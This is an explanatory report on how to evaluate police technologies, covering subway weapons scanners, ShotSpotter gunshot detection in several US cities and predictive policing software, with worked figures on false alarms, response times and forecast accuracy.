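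In October the police released the results in a four-sentence statement. They had scanned riders 2,749 times at 20 stations and found 12 knives and no guns. Another 118 scans, or 4.3%, were false alarms. The statement left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the trial a "failed pilot", City & State (2024) reported.

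If all 12 knives set off the scanner, only 12 of 130 alarms, or 9%, led to a weapon, even though the false-alarm rate sounds low. At a station where 10,000 people a day went through the scanners, the same rate would produce about 430 false alarms a day. The city would need to know how many officers it would take to handle them, but the police did not publish the staffing figures needed to work that out.

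It is harder to say why the scanners found no guns. Perhaps none of the riders had one, or the scanners missed some, or people with guns saw the scanners and used another entrance. Even if one rider in 1,000 had carried a gun, a perfect scanner would have had about a 6% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The trial was therefore a poor test of how well the scanners detect guns, however carefully officers ran it.

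A city can test this much more cheaply by having officers carry unloaded guns through the scanner, in different pockets and bags, without telling the operators who has one. If the scanner catches all of the first 59 guns, the city can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of guns carried in these ways. Staff could run the test in an afternoon, before stopping any riders.

Missed weapons were central to a case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, brought against Evolv that November. The FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone used it to stab a student. Officials then made the system more sensitive, which led to what the agency called a "50% false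 alarm rate", meaning that half of either its alarms or its scans were false.

The school's experience shows why New York's 4.3% false alarm rate is hard to judge without the miss rate. As with gunshot detectors, fewer false alarms can mean more misses. A pilot should therefore record the sensitivity setting, keep it fixed, and report both rates together.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the court order in FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the company may not make claims about detection, false alarms or test results without reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people using accepted methods. A city could ask every vendor for evidence that meets this standard before agreeing to a pilot.

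The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying. Presumably the FTC thought those schools had been able to see how the product performed. But a school could have run a 30-day trial like New York's without learning how many weapons the scanners missed. A badly designed pilot can therefore leave a buyer worse off than no pilot, because the buyer learns little about the product and has a weaker claim that the vendor misled it.

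### New Orleans

In June 2025, New Orleans police brought back ShotSpotter for a six-month trial in the city's 5th District. The city had dropped the system more than a decade earlier, partly because officials couldn't show that it reduced crime, Axios reported. The trial lasted until the end of February 2026, and in March the police told the city council that they did not recommend a long-term contract. They cited the budget and doubted that the system added enough to 911 calls, according to Hoodline's *ShotSpotter Flops in New Orleans* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of local reporting and outside research.

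The most detailed figures come from Innocence & Justice Louisiana, a legal advocacy group that analysed police dispatch records. It counted 1,399 alerts for 1,010 incidents, of which 24.3% led to a police report. Officers spent an estimated 932 hours on them, or about 55 minutes per incident. Public reports linked the system to one arrest. SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, has said that ShotSpotter "is not an arrest machine", which is a reasonable objection if the city mainly wanted to reach victims sooner.

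The trial looks somewhat better by that measure. Four of the 14 life-threatening scenes the group found had no matching 911 call. That is a much larger share than in Durham, where residents failed to call about only two of 52 incidents with victims. The numbers are small and the two studies used different definitions, so the difference may not mean much. Officials expected to pay $350,000 a year, so eight months of service would cost about $233,000, or $58,000 for each of the four scenes. The dispatch records did not include evidence inventories or case outcomes, so the group could not say what police gained at any of them.

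New Orleans would also have had trouble measuring the sensors' effect on violence. Non-fatal shootings citywide fell from 468 in 2022 to 194 in 2025, according to OPDA's *Delivering Safer Communities Through Data, Accountability, and Partnership* (2026), a presentation from the district attorney's office to the city council. Most of that period came before the sensors, and almost anything the city had tried in 2025 would have looked like a success compared with 2022.

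## Measuring whether gunshot detection works

Durham and New Orleans each tried ShotSpotter in part of the city for a year or less, too briefly to reveal an effect on violence. Other cities have run the sensors for many years, and their records let researchers follow what happens after a shot. For the technology to be useful, it has to detect the shot, officers have to reach the right spot quickly and find a victim or evidence, and that has to lead to a life saved, a crime solved or a later shooting prevented. Studies have mostly found gains in the early steps and few in those final outcomes.

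### Is an unconfirmed alert a false alarm?

*CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, examined all alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Of the 50,176 alerts, 9.1% led police to evidence of a gun crime, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*.

Critics often count alerts as false alarms when police find no evidence of a gun crime. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that ShotSpotter floods police with "false positive" reports because 89% of alerts in Chicago turned up no gun crime. But real gunfire can also leave officers with nothing to find. A revolver, for example, doesn't eject casings. A fairer test is to compare how often police find no evidence after ShotSpotter alerts and after 911 calls about gunfire.

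The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) makes that comparison, using the codes with which officers close each incident:

| Outcome | 911 calls about gunfire | ShotSpotter alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No report needed | 45% | 45% |
| Unfounded | 24% | 25% |
| Report | 14% | 16% |
| Arrest | under 1% | under 1% |

Pittsburgh's controller concluded that 63% of gunshot alerts were "productive", compared with 61% of 911 calls. Both figures include "no report needed", a code officers might well use after finding nothing. Without that code, fewer than one in five alerts or calls was productive.

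Alerts compare less well in other cities. Cook and Soliman's counts for Durham imply that police confirmed 9% of the incidents that only ShotSpotter reported and 28% of those that only residents reported. In Kansas City, Missouri, officers were 15% more likely to mark a shots-fired incident as unfounded inside the sensor area than outside it, according to *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, a Vital City article by the criminologist Eric Piza. False alerts would explain both results. But people are also more likely to call when they have seen the shooting or know someone is hurt, and those shootings are easier to confirm.

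SoundThinking argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that Chicago's inspector general audited how police used the tool rather than how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. Both objections are fair, and the inspector general admitted that the data might not allow a well-informed judgement on whether the service was worth its cost. But the office also argued that police who want to keep paying for such technology should be able to demonstrate its benefit, as WTTW News reported in *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*. Chicago was spending about $8.9 million a year on the service, and only the police could have kept better records of what officers found.

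### The 97% accuracy rate

SoundThinking's website has claimed 97% accuracy across all its customers for 2019 to 2021, with false positives at about 0.5%. Topper and Ferrazares note in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (2023) that nobody had independently tested this claim.

The published false-positive rate depends on police departments to report errors, so any error they don't report counts as a success. Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts and 250 of them are fireworks. If officers report only five of those 250, the published rate is 0.5%, although 25% of the alerts were false.

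Pittsburgh may be close to this example. In *Pittsburgh Shotspotter Notification reports*, Feathers asked the city's police for every report they had filed with the company since January 2021 about missed shootings, misclassified sounds and similar problems. The city answered that it had no such documents. Officers may have raised problems by phone, but if they raised none, the company would count every Pittsburgh alert as correct in its statistics, including the roughly one quarter that officers marked as unfounded.

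Customer reports are a better guide to missed shootings than to false alerts, at least when someone is hurt. Police learn about a wounded person anyway and have reason to ask why no alert came. An officer who finds nothing at the scene cannot tell whether the alert was wrong, and gains little by reporting it. Buyers should therefore not read the 97% as the share of alerts that are gunfire.

Live-fire tests can show how precisely a system locates gunshots, but they cannot measure false alarms, because every sound in the test is a real gunshot. Pittsburgh's police fired guns around the city for one such test, reported in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), which was written by ShotSpotter employees who owned part of the company.

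### Gunfire that nobody reports

SoundThinking's best argument is that residents don't report most gunfire. In the company's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026), chief executive Ralph Clark cites an estimate that only 12% of gunfire leads to a 911 call. The economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac calculated this figure for Washington, DC, and Oakland using ShotSpotter's own data as the record of gunfire. If half of those alerts were not gunfire, the share could be as high as 24%. Most gunfire would still go unreported, so the argument would hold, but the 12% figure isn't evidence that the alerts are accurate, because the calculation assumes they are.

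It is less clear how much of this gunfire police would miss without the sensors, because residents may call less often once sensors are installed. In Kansas City, calls about shots fired were 22% lower in the sensor area than in a comparison area. In Pittsburgh, these calls fell by about half between 2017 and 2024, although the number of people with gunshot injuries stayed near 200 a year. Two of the researchers who studied Detroit's system told The Conversation (2026) that calls dropped by 47% where the city installed sensors in 2021, then recovered after about a year. The Ford School puts the drop at 42%.

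People may stop calling because they assume the police already know. If so, some of the alerts that arrive without a call are for gunfire that someone would otherwise have reported. The Ford School goes further and argues that after a year Detroit's system was alerting police to no more gunfire than residents were. The recovery in calls doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show how many alerts were for gunfire that nobody phoned in.

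### Getting officers to the right place

*The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of gunshot detection so far. Piza led it with about $500,000 in federal funding, using more than a decade of records from Kansas City and Chicago. Both cities installed ShotSpotter in 2012. Kansas City kept it to about 3.5 square miles, while Chicago expanded from three square miles to roughly 100 in 2017 and 2018.

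In Kansas City, the alert came a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire. In more than a quarter of cases, the alert and the call placed the shots on streets that did not cross. These comparisons cover only incidents with both an alert and a call, and the researchers lacked the data to make them in Chicago.

They also used GPS data from patrol cars. When Kansas City officers responded to shots fired, they stopped an average of 36 metres from the location in a ShotSpotter alert, compared with 55 metres from the location in a 911 call. Once within 500 metres of the location, they took 267 seconds to arrive, compared with 391. In Chicago the difference was much smaller, 139 seconds compared with 149. Because these times start at 500 metres, they mostly reflect how easily officers found the spot, and they don't include the 93-second head start.

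The response times for shootings with victims were mixed. In Kansas City, officers took 45 seconds longer to reach non-fatal shootings after a gunshot detection alert than after a call, but they reached fatal shootings far sooner after an alert. In Chicago, the differences were ten seconds or less, with officers arriving faster after alerts for one type of shooting and slower for the other.

SoundThinking lists six studies that found faster responses to gunfire. In Camden, New Jersey, for example, police took 3.7 minutes to respond with ShotSpotter and 5.4 without it. Milwaukee's results were mixed, and a Detroit study found no difference.

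In Pittsburgh, the sixth on the list, the controller found in an audit that police were about 63% faster with ShotSpotter, but this covers only the time until a dispatcher assigned a car and the car set off. SoundThinking puts the gain at about five minutes. It attributes this figure to a councilwoman who cited the audit when speaking about alerts in 2025, but the audit's response data end in 2023.

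Overall, the evidence for faster and more precise responses to gunfire is good, though the gain varies from several minutes to nothing.

### Evidence, arrests and prevented shootings

To find out whether the sensors also reduced shootings, Piza and his team needed a comparison area as violent as the one with sensors. They built an artificial one from street segments elsewhere in the city, weighting each segment so that the weighted total matched the sensor area's level and trend of gun crime in the years before installation.

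Suppose the sensor area had 40 shootings in one year and 50 in the next, both before installation. A computer searches for weights on the segments outside the area that make their weighted totals 40 and 50 too. If the weighted total is 45 in the year after installation and the sensor area has 43 shootings, the estimated effect is two fewer shootings.

In Kansas City, police collected 30.4% more ballistic evidence in the sensor area than in the comparison area. They also recovered 11.2% more guns, though that difference was just short of statistical significance. But evidence collection was also up by 29.7% in the surrounding streets, which had no sensors. Piza and colleagues interpret this as the benefit spreading outwards. Another police effort concentrated in that part of the city could have produced the same pattern, in which case the sensors account for less of the extra evidence.

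The extra evidence did not raise the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve, usually by arrest. In individual shootings with victims in Kansas City, police were no more likely to recover casings or guns in the sensor area than in similar cases elsewhere. Much of the extra evidence therefore probably came from gunfire that hit nobody. Those casings can still help if the same gun is used in a later shooting, but often there will be no serious case for police to solve with them. In Chicago, police recovered more guns, particularly at fatal shootings, but still did not solve more cases.

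The sensors also did not prevent shootings in either city. In Chicago, the sensor areas had an estimated 15.6 more fatal and 77.5 more non-fatal shootings. The sensors probably did not cause these additional shootings. Chicago expanded the system after a surge of violence in 2016 and started with the worst-hit districts, so the comparison area may not have captured everything driving violence there.

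Detroit's arrest figures are harder to interpret. According to police data that researchers obtained through a records request, only two of 5,853 alerts from the first installation led to an arrest, while 798 led police to a firearm. Officers are unlikely to have found guns at nearly 800 scenes and arrested someone at only two, so the arrest records may well be incomplete. Tian An Wong, one of the researchers, also said that arrest rates were the wrong measure of success.

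Police Chief Todd Bettison credits ShotSpotter with many more arrests, and said that without it "a lot of families wouldn't have the justice they deserve". News reports quote him giving two figures for 2025, 78 arrests and 256, and the police did not respond when The Conversation asked which was right. Either could be true, because the city had expanded the system since the period the researchers studied. But counting the arrests that began with an alert does not show how many of those people police would have caught anyway.

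*The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* (Davis et al.), a second Detroit study, compared areas that got sensors in March 2021 with areas that had to wait until October 2022. It found no significant change in clearance rates for any type of crime. It estimated that violent crime fell by 6.5% and concluded that the technology reduces it. However, that fall is statistically significant only by a looser standard than the usual 5% threshold, and by the same standard nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%. It would be inconsistent to attribute only the first change to ShotSpotter.

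The strongest evidence that the sensors prevent crime comes from Winston-Salem, North Carolina. A study there by Dennis Mares and Andrew Buettner, which SoundThinking cites, found a 24% drop in aggravated assaults and homicides in the coverage area. They valued the benefit at $5–8 million a year, for a system costing at most $350,000. Almost all of that value depends on whether the sensors caused the drop. Kansas City and Chicago, which have longer records, had no such drop, and Piza writes that most earlier studies also found no reduction in crime.

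These results don't rule out a small benefit. VerBruggen (2025), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that many of the studies have wide margins of error. He also argues that results depend on whether a department has enough officers to answer alerts and can process ballistic evidence quickly. A city with a crime lab backlog would gain little from collecting more shell casings.

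### Slower responses to other emergencies in Chicago

Officers searching for shell casings can't answer other calls. Chicago's police responded to about 70 gunshot alerts a day and spent around 20 minutes on each. With about three officers per alert, that adds up to roughly 75 hours of police time a day.

The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares studied how gunshot detection affected police response times to other emergencies. Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts got full coverage on different dates between January 2017 and May 2018, and the other ten never did. The economists could therefore compare the change in response times after a district's sensors went live with the change over the same period in districts without sensors.

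The study used records of the city's most urgent class of 911 calls from 2016 to 2022, excluding ShotSpotter alerts, and adjusted for district, date, hour and type of call. It found little sign that response times in the two groups of districts were already diverging in the year before installation.

According to the published version, Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to calls unrelated to gunfire, and officers arrived 13% later. The 2023 draft puts the delays at about one minute and nearly two minutes. It also shows that they were worse when a district was short of officers:

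| Officers on duty in the district | Increase in time to dispatch | Increase in time to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 23% | 13% |
| More than the median | 14% | 8% |
| Fewer than the median | 27% | 17% |

One would expect that pattern if alerts were keeping officers busy. The delays were also longest in the evening and at night, when most alerts come in. In districts with sensors, each extra alert in a day added about six seconds to the average dispatch time and eight to the average arrival time. At about six alerts a day, arrivals would be about 48 seconds later, which is half of the full delay, and some of the other half may have a different cause.

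Chicago was also opening new police data centres and issuing body cameras in those years, but the delays remained after the economists adjusted for both. Officers did not record an arrival time for about 45% of calls, so the dispatch result is more reliable than the arrival result. When the economists left out the ten districts that never got sensors, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to count as evidence on their own.

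The delays also made arrests less likely. Police made an arrest on about 2% of urgent calls, and that rate fell by 9%, or roughly two arrests per 1,000 calls. At about 73 such calls per district per day, the 12 districts together would lose one or two arrests a day. Topper and Ferrazares also found that about 2.2% of ShotSpotter alerts ended in an arrest, which at 70 alerts a day is again one or two. These rough figures suggest that the system may have added very few arrests overall. The city may still have preferred the new mix of arrests if it included more people with illegal guns. However, the draft found some of the largest losses in domestic battery cases, where the chance of an arrest fell by 14%.

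Gunshot detection can speed up responses to gunfire while slowing responses to everything else, since the same officers handle both. The delay also depends partly on policy. Chicago gave every alert the same top priority as a 911 call about a threat to life, but a city could give lower priority to an alert for a single shot when nobody has called. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports faster responses after Chicago switched the sensors off in 2024, but SoundThinking disputes its method.

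### Saving lives

SoundThinking (2024) complained that New York's audit "measures the wrong thing", because it ignored how ShotSpotter saves lives. The complaint has merit, because a wounded person whom nobody has called about may bleed to death, yet the confirmed-shooting rate counts that case the same as a few casings in an empty car park. SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology* says that in 2020 police in Oakland found 101 victims who survived and for whom there was no 911 call. But this count doesn't show how many of them would have died if help had come later.

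The best-known estimate is for Chicago, from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, in *Researchers* (2024), a newspaper op-ed with published code. The researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors, where the neighbourhoods should be most alike. Overall, 17% of the people shot died. After ShotSpotter went live, the rate was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors. There were 2,124 shootings in the covered districts in 2023, so the estimate is

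0.04 × 2,124 ≈ 85 lives a year.

The researchers themselves gave this only "a 3-in-4 chance", according to the Star Tribune. That falls well short of the usual 5% threshold.

The estimate of 85 also looks high compared with the company's own figure. SoundThinking says that police in Chicago found and helped 400 victims over five years, or 80 a year. Even if all 80 would otherwise have died, ShotSpotter would have saved fewer than 85. The estimate could still be right if ShotSpotter also saved many victims someone had already called about, by bringing help sooner or to a more exact location.

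Studies elsewhere have not found an effect on deaths. In Camden, victims reached hospital sooner but were no less likely to die, and in Kansas City the share of shootings that were fatal did not change. Small cities have too few shootings for a reliable test, so these results are limited evidence against the Chicago estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of victims who die from 17% to 13%, researchers would need about 1,250 gunshot victims with the technology and as many without it.

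A full count of lives saved or lost would also include people who were not shot. Topper and Ferrazares found, in a draft paper, that police arrived 69 seconds later on calls for medical help in Chicago. Ambulance crews there may have to wait for the police if a scene is dangerous, so some patients may have waited longer for treatment. Nobody has yet combined this effect with the effect on gunshot victims to estimate whether the system saved lives overall.

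### Stops in neighbourhoods with sensors

Chicago put its sensors in the districts with the most gun violence, on the South and West Sides, where many residents are Black or Latino. Over 17 months, the inspector general tied 1,056 investigatory stops directly to alerts, equal to about 2% of all alerts. Even if all of these stops were justified, they happened only in neighbourhoods with sensors.

The alerts may also have affected stops made when officers weren't responding to one. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* reports evidence that the technology had changed how some officers dealt with residents where alerts were frequent. An officer who thinks a street has constant gunfire may be quicker to suspect the people on it, even on a day without an alert. If fireworks triggered some of those alerts, residents would be under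 suspicion partly because of the system's mistakes.

By contrast, Piza's research found that gunshot detection had no impact on levels of enforcement, according to a summary in Policing Insight. *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (Piza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stops and arrests cluster around alerts in time and place. Such a test is good at detecting stops made within minutes or hours of an alert. It could easily miss a stop made the following week by an officer who had the area's reputation in mind, which is the kind of change that worried the inspector general. Police could help settle the question by recording, for every stop, whether the officer relied on a particular alert or on the area's history of alerts.

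## Measuring whether predictive policing tools work

Predictive policing software systematically forecasts where crime is likely, as officers do informally when they expect trouble on a street because of its history of gunshot alerts. Before paying for it, city officials need to know whether the software picks better places than a simple crime map, and whether sending officers there reduces crime. Accurate forecasts don't help if officers ignore them. If crime does fall, the cause may be the extra patrols, which the city could have sent without the software.

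### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast of places is the prediction accuracy index:

index = (share of crimes caught) / (share of area flagged)

If 6% of a city's burglaries happen inside flagged boxes that cover 2% of its area, the index is 6/2 = 3. Boxes placed at random would score about 1.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, used the index to test the PredPol algorithm in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides an area into squares 150 metres wide and calculates a risk for each:

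risk = background rate + the sum, over past crimes, of *θωe*^(−*ωt*)

The background rate reflects crime in that square over the past year. Each crime adds a risk that fades over the days *t* since it happened. *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and *ω* is how quickly the added risk fades. If *θ* were 0.2 and *ω* 0.1, a burglary would add 0.02 expected burglaries a day at first and about half that a week later. The software flags the 20 riskiest squares for each shift.

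The researchers compared these boxes with the same number chosen by police analysts, on days when officers did not patrol the boxes being scored. They also calculated how well a simple map of the previous seven days' crime would have performed. The table gives the share of crimes each method predicted, with the index in brackets.

| Area | Software | Analyst | Seven-day map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% (85) | 6.8% (60) | 6.2% (51) |
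| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% (56) | 4.0% (33) | 3.5% (30) |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% (3.5) | 2.1% (1.6) | 2.9% (2.2) |

Any method that found the busy streets would score highly in Maidstone, because it is a large district with concentrated crime and the boxes covered only 0.11% of it. So the software did not work 24 times better there than in Los Angeles, even though its index was 24 times higher. A vendor that advertises an index of 85 should also give the score of a simple map of the same place. By that comparison, the software caught 1.6 to 1.9 times as much crime as the seven-day map.

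Even this may overstate the software's advantage, because it had a year of data. In Los Angeles, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were a month later. Much of its advantage probably came from recognising long-standing trouble spots, which a free map of the past year's crime would also show. Mohler and colleagues cite other research in which statistical models beat maps of this kind, but they did not report results for a one-year map in their own trial.

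The score also depends on what counts as the flagged area. In Philadelphia, the HunchLab program flagged three 500-foot-wide squares in each police district. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports average scores between 8 and 25 for property crime in five districts. But a square was little bigger than a city block, and officers had to drive through the surrounding streets to patrol it. With the neighbouring squares included, the flagged areas had 13.9% of the crimes in 6.8% of the land, a score of about 2.

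Finally, software can score high on the index even when very few crimes occur in the boxes it predicts. In southwest Los Angeles, 46 crimes occurred in the predicted boxes over 117 days. At 40 boxes a day, that is about one crime for every 100 boxes. The software was far better than chance, but an officer who visited every box would nearly always have found nothing.

A city can run a silent test like Kent's before it buys. Each day, the vendor and the city's analyst choose the same number of boxes, and staff take an equal number from a one-year crime map. Nobody patrols the boxes, and after some months staff count the crimes in each set. Even if the vendor's boxes contain the most crimes, the software may not be worth its price. But software that only matches the analyst could be worth buying if it is cheap, since the Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day choosing boxes.

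### Does acting on the forecast reduce crime?

A silent test can't show whether patrols in the boxes prevent crime. Concentrating police on crime hot spots often reduces crime. A review that Ratcliffe and colleagues cite found notable reductions in 80% of such efforts, so a fair test of the software has to compare patrols that follow its forecasts with patrols that follow an ordinary map.

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested crime forecasts in a federally funded experiment in 2012, and RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published an evaluation in 2014. The department built its own statistical model to identify 400-foot-wide squares with at least a 40% predicted chance of a property crime in the next month. Three randomly chosen districts used overtime patrols in those squares, while three similar districts used overtime patrols where crimes had recently clustered. RAND found no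 statistically significant evidence that property crime fell more in the districts using the forecasts.

The trial covered only six districts with few crimes a month in each, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Officers also did not follow the plan. The monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy never took place, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the seven months. In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of the districts was 35% lower than in their comparison districts. Those two had a dedicated sergeant and about 2,000 officer-hours each, compared with 1,172 in the third district, which saw no significant change.

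The early result may reflect the extra work, the sergeant's approach or luck, none of which depends on a forecast. RAND also raised the possibility that the model added too little to what police already knew, and questioned whether they needed a predictive map at all. The poor implementation also matters, because a department that can't keep up the patrols for seven months with grant money and researchers watching will probably struggle to do so with its own budget.

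Supporters usually cite a trial in Los Angeles, which ran in three police divisions over 510 days of testing between 2011 and 2013. A random draw decided each day whether officers received a map with boxes chosen by the software or by an analyst. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know which kind they had. Mohler and colleagues concluded that software-guided patrols cut crime by 7.4%, while analyst-guided patrols had no statistically significant effect. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, a database of policing research, rates the study "very rigorous" and the strategy "effective".

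Five of the seven authors disclosed ties to PredPol, two as co-founders and three as advisers. The other two worked for the police forces in the trials. These affiliations are a reason to read the numbers closely. A buyer might misread the 7.4%, which compares patrols in the software's boxes with no patrols in boxes at all.

The estimate also comes from the link between crime and the minutes officers spent in the boxes, which were not assigned at random because officers went when they had time. They would have had less time on days with many crimes, so crime could look higher on low-patrol days even if patrols had no effect. The estimated effect per minute was about half as large on analysts' days, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

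The random draw allows a simpler comparison. Dividing the published crime counts by the number of days gives:

| Division | Crimes per day, software's boxes | Crimes per day, analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Crime was about 1% lower overall on the software's days, with a margin of error of at least six percentage points either way. The software may have prevented a few percent more crime than the analysts did, but the trial was too small to detect that. Mohler and colleagues projected that, compared with no patrols, Los Angeles would save $17.3 million a year with the software choosing the boxes and $8.2 million with analysts choosing them. Even if these projections are right, only the difference of about $9 million would be due to the software.

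The researchers in Philadelphia had no financial stake in HunchLab or its later owner. They studied how officers should use a forecast. In 2015 they randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the flagged squares at roll call. Another group also assigned a marked car to the squares for eight hours a day, and a third used an unmarked car. The last group worked as usual, without the forecasts. The trial covered property crime for three months and then, with new groups, violent crime for another three.

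In the Philadelphia experiment, property crime in the flagged areas was 31% lower with marked cars, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. The other approaches made little difference to property crime, and none clearly reduced violence. *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, an assessment by the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, concludes that the experiment did not have its intended effects.

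The five districts without forecasts had 68 property crimes in the flagged areas during the treatment shifts, or about 14 each in three months. A 31% drop would mean roughly four fewer crimes per district, for some 720 hours of a patrol car's time. With counts this small, chance variation could have hidden a useful effect, as in Durham's gunshot pilot. The researchers had also limited the software's performance by making it flag squares in quiet districts and vary its choices so that officers would not get bored.

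The Philadelphia experiment would not have justified buying HunchLab even if it had clearly succeeded, because no group sent marked cars to places picked from an ordinary map. Its result is better evidence for visible patrols than for the software.

### Forecasts that officers did not follow

When no researchers are present, a department may barely use the product. Plainfield, New Jersey, paid PredPol, which later renamed itself Geolitica, $20,500 for a first year and agreed to $15,500 for a second. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), officers visited 129 of the 23,760 boxes it produced over about ten months in 2018, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," said Captain David Guarino. Yet Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more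 than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. A city that checks a vendor's references should also ask for patrol records.

Plainfield was a good place to test accuracy because almost nobody patrolled the boxes. For The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), reporters counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the shift. Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. Of the burglary forecasts, 0.1% were correct.

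Those percentages are low mostly because the software drew so many boxes. It made 80 forecasts a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. If each crime matched one forecast, even perfect software would have been right only 1.4% of the time. The forecasts matched 20 of the 139 robberies and assaults, or 14%. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the boxes for those crimes took up roughly 2% of the city at any time, which gives an index of about 7. For burglary, the forecasts matched 8 of 116, and the index was about 2.

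The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" is therefore fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. The reporters did not test an officer with a crime map, so it is still unknown whether the software did better than that. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department raised its doubts after signing the contract, the company warned that the product might not be very effective where there was little crime.

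Los Angeles had far more data on its patrols, but the data were unreliable. Besides PredPol, the police ran Operation LASER, which marked zones with a history of gun crime and recorded how long officers spent there. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that 51% of the 138,498 hours recorded in 2018 came from cars that were not in service. Three zones included a police facility, so the system counted the time cars spent in police car parks as crime prevention. Those cars may have contributed up to a third of all the hours.

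Violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 police areas and the same or worse in six, which is about what one would expect if the program had no effect. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions about either LASER or PredPol. For PredPol, too, much of the recorded time came from parked cars or officers just driving through.

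Any city can avoid that problem by counting only the time when on-duty officers are stopped in the box. It should do so from the first day, because a vendor can otherwise present hours of "coverage" as an outcome.

### Lists of people

Software that ranks people needs a stricter test, because a wrong forecast can send police to someone's door. Chicago's Strategic Subject List used arrest and other police records to estimate who was most likely to be involved in a shooting, as a victim or offender. The police meant to warn these people and offer them help before they were hurt.

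The three researchers who had evaluated Shreveport also studied Chicago's 2013 pilot in a 2016 paper. They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One explanation the researchers offered was that officers had used the list to look for suspects. The study shows that the first version failed at its main purpose and that officers had received little guidance on what to do with a name. The comparison was not a randomised trial, and it doesn't show that later versions were equally ineffective, because the police changed the model.

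Chicago's police had expanded the scoring to hundreds of thousands of people by the time they shut it down in late 2019. In January 2020 the city's inspector general criticised the unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on who could see the results. Some scores also counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

Los Angeles's LASER program used a points system that anyone could work out by hand. Under its original rules, a person received five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points.

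The inspector general's staff visited eight areas and found that five took informal suggestions from officers and two did not use the points at all. Three areas listed people whose arrests were only for property crime, although the program targeted violence. Most people on the lists had few if any contacts with police, and officers often reported that they couldn't find them. The program may therefore have done less harm than its critics feared, but it also had little chance of preventing much violence. Nobody could judge the formula by the program's results, because not all the areas were using it.

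### When patrols create the data

Critics worry most about feedback, in which patrols produce the records that guide later patrols. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and police learn of them only through patrols. The city has ten patrols, each recording five offences a month. The first neighbourhood accounts for 60% of past records, only because police used to patrol it more.

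| Rule for sending patrols | Patrols | Offences recorded | Share in first neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 60% |
| Eight to the neighbourhood ranked highest | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 | 80% |

The old imbalance never disappears under the proportional rule, even though the neighbourhoods are identical. Under the other rule it grows, and the new records seem to confirm that the software was right. An accuracy test based on those records would also give the software a good score.

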